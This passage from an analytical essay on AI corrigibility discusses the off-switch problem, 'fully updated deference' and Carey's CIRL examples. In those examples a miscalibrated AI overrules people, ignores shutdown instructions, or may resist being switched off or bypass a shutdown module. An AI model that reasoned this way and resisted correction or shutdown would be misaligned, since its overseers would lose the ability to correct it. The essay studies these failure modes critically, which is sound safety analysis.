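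After about 235 cases, the AI's credence is 0.999. The same objection then reduces the odds only from 999:1 to 111:1, and the expected choiceworthiness is still about +1, so the AI goes ahead. Every 75 further cases offset one more independent objection. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly observes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person is irrational.

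Critics of this approach call the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain AI may let people stop it because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it would often expect to do better by learning what they know and then acting for itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off even earlier, so that it can later act on what it has learned. *The Off-Switch Game* models the human's decision as the robot's only source of information, but raises the possibility that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more and then decide.

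If the AI ends up with the right moral theory, its independence may do little harm and might even do good, since people sometimes give bad orders. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Smitha Milli and co-authors showing that, when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on her underlying preferences can serve her better than one that always obeys. The problem arises when the AI has learned all it can from a list of theories that omits the true one, because it then sees the least reason to accept correction when people most need to correct it.

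*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which more learning can't help. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a machine both pursue the human's goals, which the machine has to infer. In the example, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either +2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In one machine out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine think the two possible values are +2 and +54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it learns from the human.

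The faulty machine also ignores an instruction to shut down, because shutting down is not the better choice under either possibility it considers. The human gets −50 one time in 20, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can gain from the machines that work. If the machine obeys the off switch automatically, she can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works, she faces the loss again.

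A check of fit can fail for a similar reason. Carey considers a proposal by Milli and co-authors that a robot obey for a trial period, then act independently only if its model predicted the human's orders well. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The human always orders the good action, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly, but after the trial it performs the bad action. A moral learner would do the same if its descriptions of cases left out consent. It could correctly predict people's approval in cases where someone reads a friend's letters with permission, and then read letters without permission.

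Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on an error-free prior and value model. He would prefer a small module that programmers can verify separately and that overrides the rest of the system, although the AI must also have no incentive to remove or bypass it.

Defenders of moral uncertainty reply that the AI should take strong protest as a sign that a hypothesis is missing. Suppose all its theories permit an act, and each person has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting. Nine objections in a row would then have a probability of one in a billion. A sensible reasoner would look for a new explanation before accepting such a coincidence, just as people would if the sun failed to rise.

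The reply describes what a good learner should do, but Bayes' rule doesn't do it. Protest can only move credence among the theories on the list, so the AI also needs a check of how well each theory fits the evidence in absolute terms, and some way to propose new theories. The noise model can also make this check less sensitive. If the model allows a 1 per cent chance that a rumour has misled everybody, then nine objections and nine thousand both have a probability of about 1 per cent. A realistic noise model has to allow for such shared errors, so the AI can easily attribute the protest to one. Objections from people who couldn't have heard the same rumour would be harder to dismiss.

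Others blame the prior. They argue that an AI that gives some credence to the true values can learn them, and that its refusal to defer may then be justified. This diagnosis is fair, but the designer would have to supply a prior that covers everything that might matter. Carey regards exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values as intractable, and any approximation can introduce new errors.

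A more modest defence is that no AI will come close to learning everything it can, so it will remain uncertain enough for as long as people need it to. That may be true where evidence is scarce or ambiguous. But the AI in the dam example needed only about 235 judgments, two or three of them about dams, to start overruling a person it considered right nine times in ten.
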